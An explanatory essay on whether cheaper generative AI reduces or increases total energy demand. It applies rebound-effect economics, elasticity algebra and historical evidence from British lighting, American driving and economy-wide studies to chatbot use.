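# Rebound effects of generative AI: does cheap chatbot use replace lighter tools or add to energy demand?

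## What rebound means when the technology is a chatbot

The rebound effect is the share of an expected energy saving that disappears because people or firms respond by using more. Economists developed the concept for coal, cars and home heating, and researchers now apply it to generative AI. Chatbots such as ChatGPT make many small tasks quicker, but they use electricity in data centres. Whether they raise or lower energy use depends on how much electricity each request takes and on what the user would have done without the chatbot.

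A few years ago, a tenant who wanted to complain to her council about missed bin collections would have found a template letter online, changed the names and dates, run the spell-checker and sent it. The template and the spell-checker are lighter tools because they use less computing than a chatbot. Now she can replace the template by typing two sentences into a chatbot and sending what comes back. She can also use the chatbot alongside the old tools, pasting in the template letter for polishing and then searching the web to check the council's rules. Or, because a letter now takes two minutes, she may send some she would never have written before, about a street light and a parking fine.

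British public bodies are receiving many AI-assisted letters. Thomas (2026), in *AI-assisted emails to council adding to ‘volume and complexity’ of staff workload*, reported a growing "wave" of AI-assisted comments and complaints to Newport City Council in Wales. The Guardian reported the same trend in courts, schools and MPs' offices, according to a Chinese summary, 凤凰网's *AI投诉挤爆英国公共机构* (2026). A caseworker for one MP estimated that about half of incoming emails involve AI to some degree. The GMB union said that caseloads in some MPs' offices had doubled or more, and Transport for London received a record 4,769 freedom-of-information requests in 2025–26. It is hard to tell from these figures how many of the letters would not have been written without AI. Most of the people who used AI to email an MP might have written anyway, and Transport for London's record was only 5% above the previous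 peak.

The letters about the street light and the parking fine are induced demand, meaning use that happens only because a service became cheaper, faster or easier. Here, the change was mostly that writing a letter took less effort. In *Drowning in slop*, Freedman (2026) argues that governments have long relied on awkward procedures, often deliberately, to limit applications and complaints, and points to surges at twelve government services around the world since ChatGPT's launch. Freedman acknowledges that chatbots may not be the only reason. To measure induced demand, a researcher needs to estimate the counterfactual, or what would have happened without the chatbot, and a rising count of letters is not enough to do that.

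### Direct, indirect and economy-wide rebound

The standard definitions of rebound come from work on fuel and heating. Sorrell (2007), in *The Rebound Effect*, a review for the UK Energy Research Centre, gives the example of a 20% improvement in the fuel efficiency of cars. This would probably cut fuel use by less than 20%, because driving becomes cheaper and owners may drive further or more often. Such extra use of a service after it becomes cheaper is called direct rebound. Indirect rebound is extra energy used elsewhere with the money or time saved, such as the jet fuel for an overseas flight bought with the petrol savings. Economy-wide rebound is the total response once prices, output and investment across the economy have adjusted. It includes the direct and indirect effects, along with slower ones such as factories expanding because their costs have fallen.

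For the tenant, direct rebound would be the additional chatbot letters she writes once chatbots become cheaper. Indirect rebound would include whatever she does with the half hour she no longer spends on a letter. *From Efficiency Gains to Rebound Effects* (Luccioni, Strubell and Crawford, 2025) treats this as a separate "time rebound" whose size depends on the new activity. Reading uses little energy, while shopping or travel can use a lot. The economy-wide total would also include the council's response. Wiltshire Council is considering using AI to summarise long emails and draft first replies, 凤凰网 reports, so a chatbot letter can lead to more AI use when the council handles it.

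Sorrell adds that a rebound figure needs a time frame and a boundary, such as a household, a firm or a country. The boundary matters a good deal for chatbots because the data centre that produces the tenant's letters may be in another country. Her electricity meter barely registers them, so a study of household bills would miss nearly all of the effect.

When rebound exceeds 100%, greater efficiency raises total energy use, an outcome called backfire or the Jevons paradox. In *The Coal Question*, Jevons (1865) observed that Scottish ironmakers cut their coal use per ton of iron by more than two-thirds, and that their total coal consumption then rose tenfold. Cheaper smelting raised profits, attracted capital and lowered the price of iron, until additional furnaces burned more coal than the efficiency gains saved.

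Writers on AI do not all use these terms the same way. Luccioni and colleagues, for instance, use "induction effects" for cases in which extra consumption exceeds the resources saved. That is closer to backfire than to induced demand, which can be of any size.

### The rebound formula

As a fraction of the expected saving, rebound is

R = 1 − (actual saving / expected saving)

Suppose a service uses an amount of energy E. An improvement then lowers the energy per task by a share η, and people respond by raising the number of tasks by a share ε. Had activity stayed the same, the saving would have been ηE. In fact the service now uses E(1 − η)(1 + ε), which makes the actual saving E[η − ε(1 − η)]. Dividing this by ηE and subtracting the result from 1 leaves

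R = ε(1 − η) / η

With a 20% cut in energy per task, a service that used 100 units of energy should drop to 80.

| Rise in activity (ε) | Energy used afterwards | Actual saving | Rebound (R) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80 | 20 | 0% |
| 10% | 88 | 12 | 40% |
| 25% | 100 | 0 | 100% |
| 40% | 112 | −12 | 160% |

If energy per task falls by 20%, a 25% rise in activity wipes out the saving, and any larger rise is backfire. In general, the break-even rise is η/(1 − η), where η is the fraction by which energy per task falls. *AI adoption induces divergent net energy changes across economic sectors* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses this threshold in its model of how AI changes energy use in American buildings, factories and freight. The threshold climbs quickly as η increases, so activity has to double to cancel a 50% cut in energy per task and grow tenfold to cancel a 90% cut.

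It is easy to confuse the rebound, R, with the growth in activity, ε. In the table, a 40% rebound takes only 10% more activity. A study by He and colleagues borrows rebound percentages from older studies of transport and industry, and its main calculation uses them as growth in activity. When the researchers instead treat each percentage as the share of a saving that is lost and convert it with the formula, their central estimate of the extra energy falls by half.

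The formula also requires ε to include only the growth that the improvement caused. For Jevons's ironworks, if coal per ton of iron fell by two-thirds and total coal use rose tenfold, R is 1,450%, assuming fuel economy caused all of the growth in ironmaking. But a writer whom Jevons quotes on the iron trade attributed that growth only "in some part" to the fuel-saving "hot blast" furnace.

### Two questions that often run together

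*Expert Assessment* (2025), a review of AI's environmental risks, refers to efficiency gains "in AI or through AI". The phrase covers two separate questions that require different calculations.

Question (a), whether more efficient AI leads to more AI use, fits the rebound formula well. Computing is the service, and use goes up as the energy needed for each unit falls. *Expert Assessment* cites Meta, whose electricity demand for AI kept growing despite large efficiency gains because the gains encouraged new uses. *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025) expects this pattern to continue, with developers probably putting the gains into deeper reasoning and larger deployments even if hardware became another 10 times more efficient and software 1,000 times. This forecast is demanding because, if the two gains multiply, the amount of computing would have to grow ten-thousandfold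 to return energy use to its starting level. Whether demand can grow that much depends on its price elasticity, the percentage change in use for a 1% change in price.

Question (b) is whether chatbot use displaces enough other activity to offset its own energy use. The chatbot saves the tenant time and effort, but it may well use more electricity per letter than the template did. If so, there is no energy saving to rebound from, and the formula gives a meaningless result. Suppose a chatbot letter takes three times the energy of a template letter, so that η is −200%, and she writes 10% more letters. The energy she uses for letters rises to 3.3 times its old level, yet R is −15%, which Sorrell classifies as "super conservation", a bigger saving than expected.

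Time saved is also a poor measure of energy saved. As He and colleagues note, an office's heating, lighting and shared equipment use energy at a roughly constant rate while people are in the building. A worker who finishes a report an hour early saves time, but the building uses less energy only if it closes earlier or the firm rents less space.

The same difficulty affects comparisons between AI and human writers. Luccioni and colleagues quote an estimate that AI systems emit between 130 and 1,500 times less carbon dioxide equivalent per page of text than people do. This would be a real reduction only if the emissions attributed to the writer stopped when a chatbot wrote the page instead, but the writer presumably goes on living and does something else. The researchers who made the estimate acknowledged that it leaves out professional displacement and rebound effects.

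### The displacement account

What question (b) needs is a tally of the electricity that chatbot use adds and the electricity that it makes unnecessary:

net energy = prompts × (energy per prompt − displacement rate × energy per lighter use)

The displacement rate is the average number of lighter-tool uses that each chatbot prompt replaces. Total energy use falls only if this rate exceeds the energy per prompt divided by the energy per lighter-tool use. If a prompt uses three times as much electricity as a web search, each prompt has to replace more than three searches on average.

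The energy a chatbot uses to answer a prompt is measured in watt-hours. A 10-watt light bulb uses one watt-hour in six minutes. The electricity for a prompt goes into inference, which means running a trained model rather than training it. Companies count and bill inference in tokens, chunks of text roughly the length of a short word. *From Perception to Action* (2026), which describes a chatbot that displays its own energy use, estimates the energy of a response as a fixed amount plus an amount for every token that goes in and a larger amount for every token that comes out. By this approximation, a chatbot uses nearly ten times as much electricity to write a letter ten times as long. An association of British local-government lawyers says that most complaints are now ten times as long as they used to be, 凤凰网 reports. An agent, an AI system that carries out a task over many steps and many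 model calls, can use far more inference on one instruction than a chatbot uses on one reply.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that one use of a lighter tool takes one unit of electricity and one prompt takes two. Out of 100 prompts, 50 each replace a template or a search, 30 are used alongside the old tools without replacing anything, and 20 produce letters that would not otherwise be written. The displacement rate is therefore 0.5, but it would have to be 2 to avoid a net increase in electricity use. The net effect is 100 × (2 − 0.5) = 150 extra units. If a prompt took only half a unit, the same behaviour would add nothing to electricity use.

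Using a chatbot alongside the old tools, or to write letters that would not otherwise have been written, adds nothing to the displacement rate because neither use replaces an older tool. The rate can exceed one when a single answer spares the user several searches, or fall below zero when a doubtful answer prompts a search the user would not otherwise have run. *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (2026), which follows the browsing of 45,386 households, concludes that chatbots may both replace conventional search and add to it, depending on the household and the length of the observation period.

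Rebound also depends on the product's design. *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* (2026) points out that people visit a chatbot instead of a search engine, whereas AI answers on a search page appear automatically above the results of queries people were making anyway. These answers add to electricity use unless they save a follow-up query or time spent opening other pages.

Questions (a) and (b) can have different answers for the same set of events. In the earlier example, 100 prompts used two units each. Suppose better chips and software halve the energy per prompt while use climbs to 300 prompts. AI's electricity use then rises from 200 units to 300, a rebound of 200%, so the efficiency gain has backfired. But if each prompt still displaces half a lighter use, the net addition is 300 × (1 − 0.5) = 150 units, the same as before. If the 200 additional prompts displace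 nothing, the net addition is 250 units. The 150 figure is probably too low, because many prompts that people send only because the price has dropped will be for tasks they would not have done with a template either.

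## When economic theory predicts that cheaper use raises total energy

Demand is elastic when a 1% price cut raises use by more than 1%, and inelastic when it raises use by less. In the simplest theory of rebound, making a service more efficient raises its total energy use exactly when demand is elastic, an outcome called backfire. AI departs from that theory in several ways, some of which make backfire less likely and some more.

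### The elasticity condition

Let e be the energy per token, p the price per token and σ the elasticity. If the elasticity is the same at every price, use is proportional to p^(−σ), and total energy E is energy per token times use:

E ∝ e × p^(−σ)

Now suppose that the price falls in step with energy per token, as it would if electricity were the only cost and competition forced companies to pass on every saving. Then p is proportional to e, and

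E ∝ e^(1 − σ)

If the price elasticity of demand is below one, a fall in energy per token lowers total energy use. If it is exactly one, extra use cancels the saving, and if it is above one, total energy use rises. The table shows what happens when energy per token and price both halve.

| Elasticity (σ) | Use, as a multiple of before | Change in total energy | Rebound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.41 | −29% | 41% |
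| 1.0 | 2.00 | 0% | 100% |
| 1.5 | 2.83 | +41% | 183% |

For a small improvement in efficiency, the rebound equals the elasticity. In *The Rebound Effect and Energy Efficiency Policy*, Gillingham, Rapson and Wagner (2014) therefore treat an elasticity of 0.5 as a direct rebound of 50%. They warn that this shortcut can mislead. For example, drivers may react more to the price of petrol, which they see at every fill-up, than to a change in their car's fuel economy.

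Use can rise without causing backfire. In early 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap, capable model, and American technology shares plunged. Michigan Public (2025) reported that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, responded with "Jevons paradox strikes again!" and predicted that AI use would "skyrocket" as it became more efficient. Nadella was forecasting use rather than total energy. In the top row of the table, use grows by 41% but total energy still falls by 29%.

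### Electricity is a small part of the price

The textbook condition assumes that halving the energy halves the price, but in AI most of the money goes on chips. The research group Epoch AI estimates that a typical one-gigawatt American AI data centre costs $8.5 billion a year. Epoch AI assumes electricity at 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, equipment running at 71% of capacity and a 14% overhead for cooling and other needs, which implies an electricity bill of about $590 million, or 7% of the total. The share would be about 4.5% if the computing equipment lasted only three years and 8.4% if it lasted seven. A reader commenting on Masley's *Jevons’ Paradox*, a blog essay about AI and the climate, puts the share at about 10% for the computing used in training.

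If electricity makes up about 10% of the price of a token, halving the energy per token cuts the price by only 5%. At a price elasticity of 1.1, use then rises by 5.8%, so the rebound is about 6% and total energy use falls by 47%. Under the textbook assumption that the price halves along with the energy, the same elasticity would produce a rebound of 114%. For total energy use to rise after a 5% price cut, the elasticity would have to exceed about 13.5, which would be extraordinary for any product. Electricity's share of the price is probably even smaller than 10%, because the price also has to cover staff, training and any profit.

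This result depends heavily on the source of the saving. A new chip that costs the same and works at the same speed on half the power fits the example. But suppose better software lets an existing chip produce twice as many tokens an hour while drawing the same power. The energy and chip cost per token both halve. If the price also halves, an elasticity of 1.1 is enough for backfire.

Sorrell and Dimitropoulos (2007) argue in *UKERC Review of Evidence for the Rebound Effect* that rebound need not be small just because energy is a small part of costs, since energy-saving technologies often save labour and capital too, though this depends on the technology. In AI, energy savings and cost savings do seem to go together. According to Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, software and hardware improvements are reducing both the money and the energy needed for a given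 level of capability.

### When the price falls faster than the energy

Token prices can also fall because chips get cheaper, companies accept lower profits or investors subsidise use. Suppose the price halves while energy per token falls by only 30%. If demand is inelastic, with a price elasticity of 0.8, use rises by 74%. Total energy then rises by 22% (0.7 × 1.74 = 1.22).

In general, total energy rises when

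σ > ln(e₀/e₁) / ln(p₀/p₁)

where the subscripts 0 and 1 mark the values before and after the change. With these numbers the threshold is about 0.51 instead of one. The faster prices fall relative to energy per token, the less elastic demand has to be for total energy to grow.

Most of the extra use behind the 22% rise has nothing to do with energy efficiency, so the rise is not backfire. If electricity made up 10% of the original price, then without the 30% energy saving the price would have fallen to 53% of its old level instead of 50%. Use and total energy would each have risen by about 66%. The efficiency gain therefore held the increase in energy to 22%, and its own rebound was only about 11%. Gillingham and colleagues likewise count only the growth that efficiency caused.

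A company's electricity use can therefore rise every year even though each efficiency gain keeps it lower than it would otherwise have been. The 22% is the relevant figure for judging whether AI will strain the grid, and the 11% is the relevant one for deciding whether to fund more efficient chips.

### When an extra prompt costs nothing

Both worked examples assume that users pay by the token. Many businesses do, and their purchases are the main evidence on how demand responds to token prices. But Ostrovsky reports that over 90% of American AI users rely on free chatbots. They pay nothing before or after an efficiency gain, so they have no price change to respond to. Similarly, a flat monthly fee affects whether someone subscribes, but each additional prompt is free until the user reaches a limit.

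A tenant who uses a chatbot to write to her council notices how much typing a letter takes, how long she waits and whether the result is good enough to send. She will not know if the cost of running the chatbot halves. The saving affects her only if the company uses it to, for example, raise the daily limit, give free users a better model or build the chatbot into her email. Her use could therefore rise sharply without any change in price, or stay flat after a large fall in costs.

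Changes in quality make rebound harder to measure, even for ordinary appliances. Gillingham and colleagues describe a field experiment in which households received efficient new washing machines and washed slightly more clothes by running fuller loads. The new machines were also larger and gentler than the old ones. Gillingham and colleagues therefore distinguish the response to a pure efficiency gain, with everything else about the product unchanged, from the response to a new product that happens to be more efficient. A new chatbot model nearly always falls in the second category, since it tends to be cheaper to run, faster and more capable.

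Free use also changes the indirect rebound. Researchers usually estimate it from how people spend the money they save, and Gillingham and colleagues put most recent estimates at 5% to 15% of the expected energy saving. Someone who swaps a free template for a free chatbot saves time but no money. How she uses that time can easily affect energy use more than the chatbot's electricity does. Ostrovsky estimates that a free chatbot uses about 0.6 watt-hours to answer a 100-word message. A five-kilometre drive in an ordinary petrol car burns fuel containing roughly 3,000 watt-hours, as much energy as about 5,000 such replies.

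The chatbot might just as easily lower her energy use by saving her a drive to the council offices. Luccioni and colleagues cite mixed research on time savings. Early work on automation in homes and workplaces found higher resource use overall, while a study of Google's customer data found that AI navigation reduced emissions by an average of 3.4%. Neither result is strong evidence about chatbots, which mostly save time on desk work.

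### Saturation and longer reasoning

Assuming a constant elasticity simplifies the algebra, but it is unrealistic because people eventually run out of things they want done. Suppose a user would request 100 tasks a month if tasks were free, and 50 fewer for each penny charged per task. Suppose also that the energy used per task falls in proportion to the price, at one unit of energy per penny.

| Price per task (pence) | Tasks per month | Elasticity at that price | Total energy |
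|---|---|---|---|
| 1.50 | 25 | 3.0 | 37.5 |
| 1.00 | 50 | 1.0 | 50.0 |
| 0.50 | 75 | 0.33 | 37.5 |
| 0.25 | 87.5 | 0.14 | 21.9 |

As a service gets cheaper, efficiency gains go from raising the same user's total energy use (backfire) to lowering it. Early gains make many tasks affordable for the first time, but later gains add fewer because most tasks are already affordable. An elasticity measured while a technology is new and expensive may therefore overstate how much demand will grow once it is cheap.

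*Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* accepts that saturation limited the growth of earlier kinds of computing as markets matured and people ran out of attention, but argues that reasoning models have no such limit. These models write out intermediate steps before answering, and some methods have them explore several lines of reasoning and discard the weaker ones. More computation tends to produce better answers. Training also no longer depends only on a finite stock of human writing, because models can generate practice material and other models can grade it.

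On this account, energy use can grow even if users ask no more questions. If energy per token halves but the model writes six times as many tokens to reach an answer, each answer takes three times the energy. The token is therefore a poor unit of service, because the tenant wants a letter and doesn't care how many tokens it takes. Ostrovsky sees a similar pattern in model size, where larger, more capable models attract more customers and their energy use outweighs the efficiency savings.

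The paper on reasoning AI goes too far in calling this demand "virtually unbounded". Extra computation is worth buying only if someone values the improvement. Further reasoning soon adds nothing but delay to a complaint about missed bins, whereas a drug company might pay for much more. Budgets also limit demand. A developer with a fixed computing budget buys twice as much when the price halves, which is an elasticity of one. If energy per unit of computing also halves, the developer's total energy use stays flat unless the budget grows. If energy per unit falls by only 30%, as in the earlier example, total energy use rises by 40% on the same budget.

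Sharma (2024) suggests in *The Jevons Paradox In Cloud Computing* that budgets grow because efficient data centres earn more revenue per unit of electricity, and companies reinvest that revenue in more data centres. The larger system then uses more electricity. In Sharma's model, borrowed from thermodynamics, a company's annual electricity use is proportional to all the revenue it has ever earned, and greater efficiency makes both grow faster. Figures from Meta and Google for 2016 to 2022 fit this proportional relationship well.

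The fit is weaker evidence than it looks, because it covers only two companies over seven years in which nearly everything about them was growing, and two steadily rising series often correlate. Sharma also measures efficiency as revenue per joule, so a company that raised its advertising rates would count as more efficient without saving any energy. The reinvestment explanation is plausible, but these data cannot show how much of the growth came from using electricity more efficiently.

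### The Khazzoom–Brookes postulate

So far the argument has concerned one service. In the 1980s, the economists Daniel Khazzoom and Leonard Brookes separately argued that saving energy could increase its use across a whole economy. Saunders (1992) restated their idea in terms of growth theory in *The Khazzoom-Brookes postulate and neoclassical growth*. The postulate is that, if the real price of energy stays fixed, efficiency gains raise energy consumption above what it would have been without them.

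Brookes supported this with the history of electrification, which made whole factories more productive, and output grew faster than energy use per unit of output fell. Sorrell and Dimitropoulos reply that this evidence is mainly about switching to a better form of energy rather than using the same energy more efficiently. Brookes also argued that efficiency had helped economies absorb oil-price shocks and settle at a higher level of consumption than they otherwise could have. Sorrell and Dimitropoulos find that this argument depends on demand for useful energy always growing faster than income, an assumption based on a single study that nobody has updated.

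Brookes's best point may be his objection to a common way of estimating the savings from efficiency, which is to multiply today's output by the energy intensity of some earlier year. If the economy could not have grown as it did without the efficiency gains, today's output could not have been produced at that earlier intensity. The same mistake is easy to make with AI. Multiplying this year's prompts by the energy per prompt of three years ago gives an enormous saving, but many of those prompts exist only because chatbots became so much cheaper to run.

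Saunders's model treats the economy as a single producer that combines capital, labour and energy. Its prediction depends on the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily firms can use energy in place of the other two. In one common version, the Cobb–Douglas production function, firms always spend the same share of their income on energy. Suppose that share is 5% and each unit of energy starts to do twice as much work. Firms use this cheaper energy service in place of labour and capital until energy again takes 5% of their spending. With capital, labour and the price of energy held fixed, output and energy use both rise by 3.7%. Because energy use was expected to fall by 50%, the rebound is 107%. Over time, higher output would also pay for more capital, which would increase energy use further.

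Here energy is an even smaller share of costs than in the token example, where the rebound was 6%. The results differ because of the assumption about substitution. Gillingham and colleagues point out that the rebound in this type of model drops to zero if firms must combine energy, labour and capital in fixed proportions. They object that the right choice of equations can produce almost any result, and that Saunders's single-sector economy makes backfire possible by construction. They think energy and other inputs are more often complements, which firms need together, than substitutes.

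Gillingham and colleagues cite one model of the economy that sets the elasticity of substitution at 0.8, though they suspect the true elasticity is lower. A value of 0.8 rules out much of the case for backfire, but rebound can still be large. In the simple model, doubling efficiency would then cut energy per unit of output by 13% instead of 50%, so about three-quarters of the expected saving would disappear even before output grows.

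Data centres use chips and electricity in nearly fixed proportions, since a company cannot make up for missing chips by feeding more power to the ones it has. Substitution happens mostly outside the data centre, when a firm uses AI in place of staff time or older software. Saunders also found that efficiency gains in labour and capital raise energy use by making the economy larger. A chatbot that made office workers much more productive could raise energy use in this way even if its own energy efficiency never improved. Strictly, that increase would be due to economic growth caused by AI, not a rebound from saving energy.

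Saunders's result depends on the strong assumptions that new technology is free, markets are perfectly competitive, everyone has a job and the energy price never changes. The assumption of a constant energy price fits AI badly where data centres compete for limited power. Sorrell and Dimitropoulos conclude that the evidence does not support the postulate as a general rule, though they think it deserves more attention than energy analysts have given it. Theory has not settled the question since. Heun, Semieniuk and Brockway (2025) write in *Energetic and Economic Aspects of Rebound, Part I* that a lack of solid analytical foundations still hinders measurement of rebound.

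### Can efficiency contain AI's energy use?

The argument that making AI more efficient will raise its total energy use, an outcome called backfire, is strongest if AI is treated as a general-purpose technology, one that spreads into many industries and keeps improving, as steam engines and electric motors did. Sorrell and Dimitropoulos expect backfire to be most likely for such technologies, especially early on and when businesses use them, and unlikely for something like home insulation, which saves energy and does little else. Generative AI is young, businesses are adopting it widely, and its efficiency gains cut the cost of a product that people keep finding new uses for.

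Luccioni and colleagues argue against a forecast by Patterson and colleagues that the carbon footprint of training AI would "plateau, then shrink". They note that Nvidia shipped 3.7 million AI chips in 2024, over a million more than in 2023, even though the chips were becoming more efficient. They acknowledge that similar alarms about computing during the dot-com boom proved wrong, but see no reason to assume that AI will follow the same path. The chip figures show that growth outran efficiency, but not that efficiency caused the growth, since the same pattern would appear if investors had simply decided to spend more on AI.

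The cause of growing demand may not matter much for policy, because efficiency can't be relied on to limit total energy use when demand is growing quickly for any reason. The paper on reasoning AI therefore proposes caps on the energy available to data centres, or taxes that make users pay for environmental damage. A cap limits energy use whatever the elasticity is, though it may also block uses that are worth more than the harm they do.

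Gillingham and colleagues think the fear of backfire is largely misplaced. Most of the better estimates they found for petrol and household electricity imply direct rebounds of 5% to 25%. In their judgment, the total rebound would not be expected to exceed 60% in most cases: 30% from consumers' own responses, 25% from lower energy prices and 5% from economic growth.

The price component of the rebound is always smaller than the original energy saving. When one group of users needs less energy, the price of energy falls and others buy more. The share of the saving lost this way is roughly d/(d + s), where d is the elasticity of demand for energy and s is the elasticity of supply. Severin Borenstein, an energy economist whose calculations Gillingham and colleagues use, estimated this share at around 30% for oil, with a demand elasticity of 0.4 and a supply elasticity of 1.0. Borenstein also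 points out that any cost of achieving the efficiency gain leaves people with less money to spend on other things, which usually shrinks the rebound.

These estimates come from mature markets in which people already had cars and air conditioners, so they are a poor guide to a product that hardly anyone used before late 2022. Gillingham and colleagues call innovation a "wild card" because efficiency gains in one field may lead to inventions in others, and nobody has a good way to measure this. For AI, the effect of such inventions could be the largest of all. Their case is much stronger for narrow improvements, such as better cooling or chips that draw less power, because electricity is a small share of the price and any response is therefore small.

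### When extra use is worth its energy

Gillingham and colleagues also argue that rebound is not necessarily bad. People who buy an efficient car drive more because they value the extra trips. The added use makes society worse off only if the harm to others, such as pollution, exceeds the benefit to the user. A policy that suppressed all rebound would save energy but lose those benefits.

This reasoning is weaker for free chatbots. A driver who pays for petrol has judged the trip to be worth the price of the fuel, but the tenant who sends a free prompt has judged only that it is worth a few seconds of typing, and someone else pays for the electricity and the chips. The harm may also be unrelated to energy. If she sends a long chatbot-written complaint about a street light that the council was already repairing, the main harm is probably the time an employee has to spend answering it.

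Masley defends extra AI use by arguing that growth in AI's own emissions is bad for the climate only if it raises total emissions. He compares AI to solar panels. As panels became cheaper and took less energy to make, manufacturers produced so many that total emissions from making them rose. But if a panel prevents ten units of carbon for every unit emitted in making it, that growth is good for the climate. Masley leans towards thinking that AI will also prevent more emissions than it causes, through uses such as running power grids and buildings more efficiently, though he is not certain.

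A chatbot prompt may replace a web search or nothing at all, whereas a solar panel can replace electricity from fossil fuels almost every time the sun shines. One reader objected that generative AI accounts for most of the growth in power demand, while the savings seem to come from other kinds of AI. Masley conceded that he would be surprised if chatbots specifically were doing much for the climate. He suggested they might help indirectly, by drawing money and researchers into AI and funding better chips, but said his case would be weaker if those indirect benefits did not exist.

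## What happened with lighting, cars, data centres and earlier digital services

Records on lighting, cars and computing go back far enough to show how much people's use of a service changes when it gets cheaper, and whether they eventually have all they want.

### Three centuries of British lighting

Fouquet and Pearson (2012), in *The Long Run Demand for Lighting*, compiled British lighting prices and consumption from 1711 onwards, using candle records, gas company accounts and electricity statistics. They converted every fuel into lumen-hours, a measure of the light it delivers. A 60-watt incandescent bulb gives about 700 lumens, so a million lumen-hours is the light from one such bulb left on continuously for about two months.

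| Year | Price of a million lumen-hours (£, 2000 prices) | Light used per person (thousand lumen-hours) | Price elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1800 | 8,000 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| 1850 | 2,600 | 13 | 1.5 |
| 1900 | 250 | 255 | 0.9 |
| 1950 | 18 | 3,100 | 0.5 |
| 2000 | 2.50 | 13,000 | 0.6 |

People's use of light responded far more strongly to price and income in the nineteenth century than in the twentieth. If the price and income elasticities had both been one, light use per person would have grown less than 60-fold between 1800 and 1900, but it grew more than 200-fold. The same assumption gives 500-fold growth in the twentieth century, when the increase was about 50-fold. This comparison does not depend on a statistical model, so the change in behaviour is more certain than the exact elasticities in the table.

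To separate the effects of price and income, Fouquet and Pearson fitted models to overlapping fifty-year periods and averaged the results around each year. The price elasticity was about 1.2 until the 1840s, peaked at 1.7 in the 1860s and fell below one around 1900. An elasticity above one implies backfire, so better lamps raised the energy used for lighting throughout the nineteenth century. After that they lowered it, although extra light still offset roughly half of the expected saving, and sometimes more.

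Fouquet and Pearson suggest that people at first used artificial light mainly to finish household chores. Gas, and then paraffin for poorer homes, made it practical to work, study and socialise after dark, and demand soared. By about 1950, well-lit evenings were ordinary. The response of demand to income rose and then fell. A 10% rise in income led to about 33% more lighting in the 1890s but only 3% more by 2000. *Lessons from energy history for climate policy* (Fouquet, 2016) describes the same pattern for British energy services in general.

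Lighting took only about 1% of an average income in the early nineteenth century and 2% around 1850. Backfire can therefore happen with something that barely affects household budgets, if people want much more of it than they have.

The individual estimates are less certain than the overall pattern. Fouquet and Pearson had to interpolate lighting's share of electricity use for many of the years. For periods around 1850 to 1870, their models produced large negative income effects, which they could not explain and left out. Gas light carried less risk of fire than candles, so some of the estimated response to price may be a response to a better product.

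Tsao and Waide (2010) reached a different conclusion from much of the same data. They pooled figures from six continents and found that light use per person rose in proportion to income divided by the price of light. That implies a price elasticity of one in every period, so better lamps would never save energy. Fouquet and Pearson consider a constant elasticity unlikely, and the contrast between the two British centuries supports them. In a related paper, Tsao and colleagues projected that by 2030 the world might use ten times as much light and twice as much energy to produce it.

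Electricity use for lighting does not seem to be heading for that doubling, even though LEDs have made light far cheaper. According to the International Energy Agency (IEA), lighting in buildings and outdoors used about 2,200 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 8% of the world's electricity. Estimates that include industry range from 2,500 to 3,500 terawatt-hours. The top of that range is about a third higher than the IEA's 2005 estimate of about 2,650 terawatt-hours, which also included industry.

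Where people still lack light, the response can be as strong as it was in Victorian Britain. Fouquet and Pearson cite an estimate by Roy that the rebound for lighting in poor rural Indian households in the 1990s was between 50% and 200%. They also cite a review of earlier studies that put the rebound for household lighting at 5% to 20%.

### Cars and the cost of a driver's time

The best data on driving begin in 1966, when most Americans already had access to a car. In *Fuel Efficiency and Motor Vehicle Travel*, Small and Van Dender (2005) followed every US state from then until 2001. They estimated three equations together, for distance driven, the number of cars and their fuel efficiency. Simply comparing efficient and inefficient cars would be misleading, because people with long commutes may choose efficient cars to save on petrol.

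On average over the period, extra driving used up 4.5% of the expected fuel saving within a year and 22.2% in the long run. The long-run figure fell to 10.7% for 1997–2001, partly because incomes rose. As people earn more, their time becomes more valuable, so saving money on fuel does less to encourage extra driving. Higher incomes alone, with fuel prices at their long-run average, would have reduced the long-run rebound to 15.3%. Cheaper fuel accounts for the rest of the fall.

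Data from the 2000s made this decline look less certain. Hymel and Small (2014), in *The Rebound Effect for Automobile Travel*, added data up to 2009, which covered a surge and collapse in petrol prices. They found that drivers became more responsive to fuel costs from about 2003, and that media attention and volatile prices explained about half of the change.

| Long-run rebound for American cars | Whole period | Final years |
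|---|---|---|
| Small and Van Dender, 1966–2001 | 22.2% | 10.7% (1997–2001) |
| Hymel and Small, 1966–2009 | 29.5% | 17.8% (2000–2009) |
| Hymel and Small, allowing for a shift from 2003 | 30.9% | 25.5% (2000–2009) |

All of these estimates rely heavily on changes in petrol prices, so they may exaggerate how much more people drive when cars become more efficient. A more efficient car acts like a cut in the price of petrol, and Hymel and Small found that drivers respond about twice as strongly in the short run to a price rise as to a price cut. In *Rebound 2007*, Greene used national data from 1966 to 2007 and found that petrol prices affected how far Americans drove, but he found no support for a direct effect of fuel efficiency. Hymel and Small could not reliably measure the separate effect of fuel efficiency in their main model. In a version that also accounts for congestion, petrol prices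 had more than twice the effect of fuel efficiency.

Estimates from studies of individual drivers vary more. Small and Van Dender describe two single-year survey studies, which estimated the rebound at 4% and 87%. They distrust both because petrol prices within one year differ only between states, which also differ in congestion and how far apart people live. Odometer readings from California's smog tests are a better source. Hymel and Small report that one study using them found elasticities between 0.14 and 0.26, and another found 0.25. The second relied largely on the price spike of 2007 to 2009, when a deep recession was also changing how much people drove.

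The evidence from cars thus points to a rebound of perhaps 10% to 30%, well short of backfire. It covers only direct rebound, however.

### Estimates for whole economies

Studies that try to capture every response find larger effects. Brockway, Sorrell and colleagues (2021) reviewed 33 of these studies in *Energy efficiency and economy-wide rebound effects*. The average rebound was 58% in the 21 studies that used one common type of economic model and 71% in the 12 that used other methods. Brockway and colleagues conclude that rebound may cancel more than half of the expected savings from energy efficiency.

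The 21 studies use computable general equilibrium models, which represent an economy as a set of equations for producers, households and trade. Researchers run the model with and without an efficiency gain, such as 5% more output from each unit of energy, and compare energy use. Prices, wages and industries adjust in the model, so the results include effects that a study of drivers can't measure.

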